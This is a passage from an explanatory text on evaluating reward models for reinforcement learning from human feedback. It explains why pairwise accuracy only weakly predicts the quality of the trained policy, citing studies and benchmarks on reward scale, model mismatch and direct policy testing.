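They attribute this to how policy gradient methods work. A response gains probability if its reward is above the policy's current average, and gains faster if it is already common. Misjudging a response that stays below the average therefore does little harm. Some errors even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a much more common one has 0.8 and all others have −1. Training on the true rewards first concentrates the policy on the 0.8 response, where progress can stall for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives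 this response −1 avoids the delay.

Shang and colleagues used this to define a modified accuracy that does not count a ranking error if the worse response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal rewards. For example, dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the policy gradient 1,000 times smaller.

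Accuracy is more useful for detecting reward models that are too poor to use. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on training agents to respect privacy, untrained judges predicted 43% to 52% of human preferences, close to chance, and using one as the reward made the policy worse. Training raised accuracy by 29 to 34 percentage points. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, low scores also roughly predicted worse policies. Above a score of about 50, however, policies were similarly good whatever the score, up to the highest tested, 68.5. Mismatches between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the score, and performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different base model or had been trained on different prompts.

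Some of the weak correlations may arise because the reward models being compared are so similar. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracies on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of training. A measure that also checks the judge's stated reasons predicted those results better. The choice of test pairs also matters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a significantly higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks.

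Held-out accuracy also omits the coverage term in the offline bounds, which may help explain the weak correlations. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the trained policy directly. If people compare 1,000 of its responses with those of the old policy, the measured win rate is typically within 1.6 percentage points of the true one. This requires new comparisons for every policy, and it shows only whether the policy improved, not how far it is from the best policy. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) introduces POSTPI, an algorithm that builds a safety test into training and gives high-confidence guarantees about a policy's performance without direct knowledge of the true reward.
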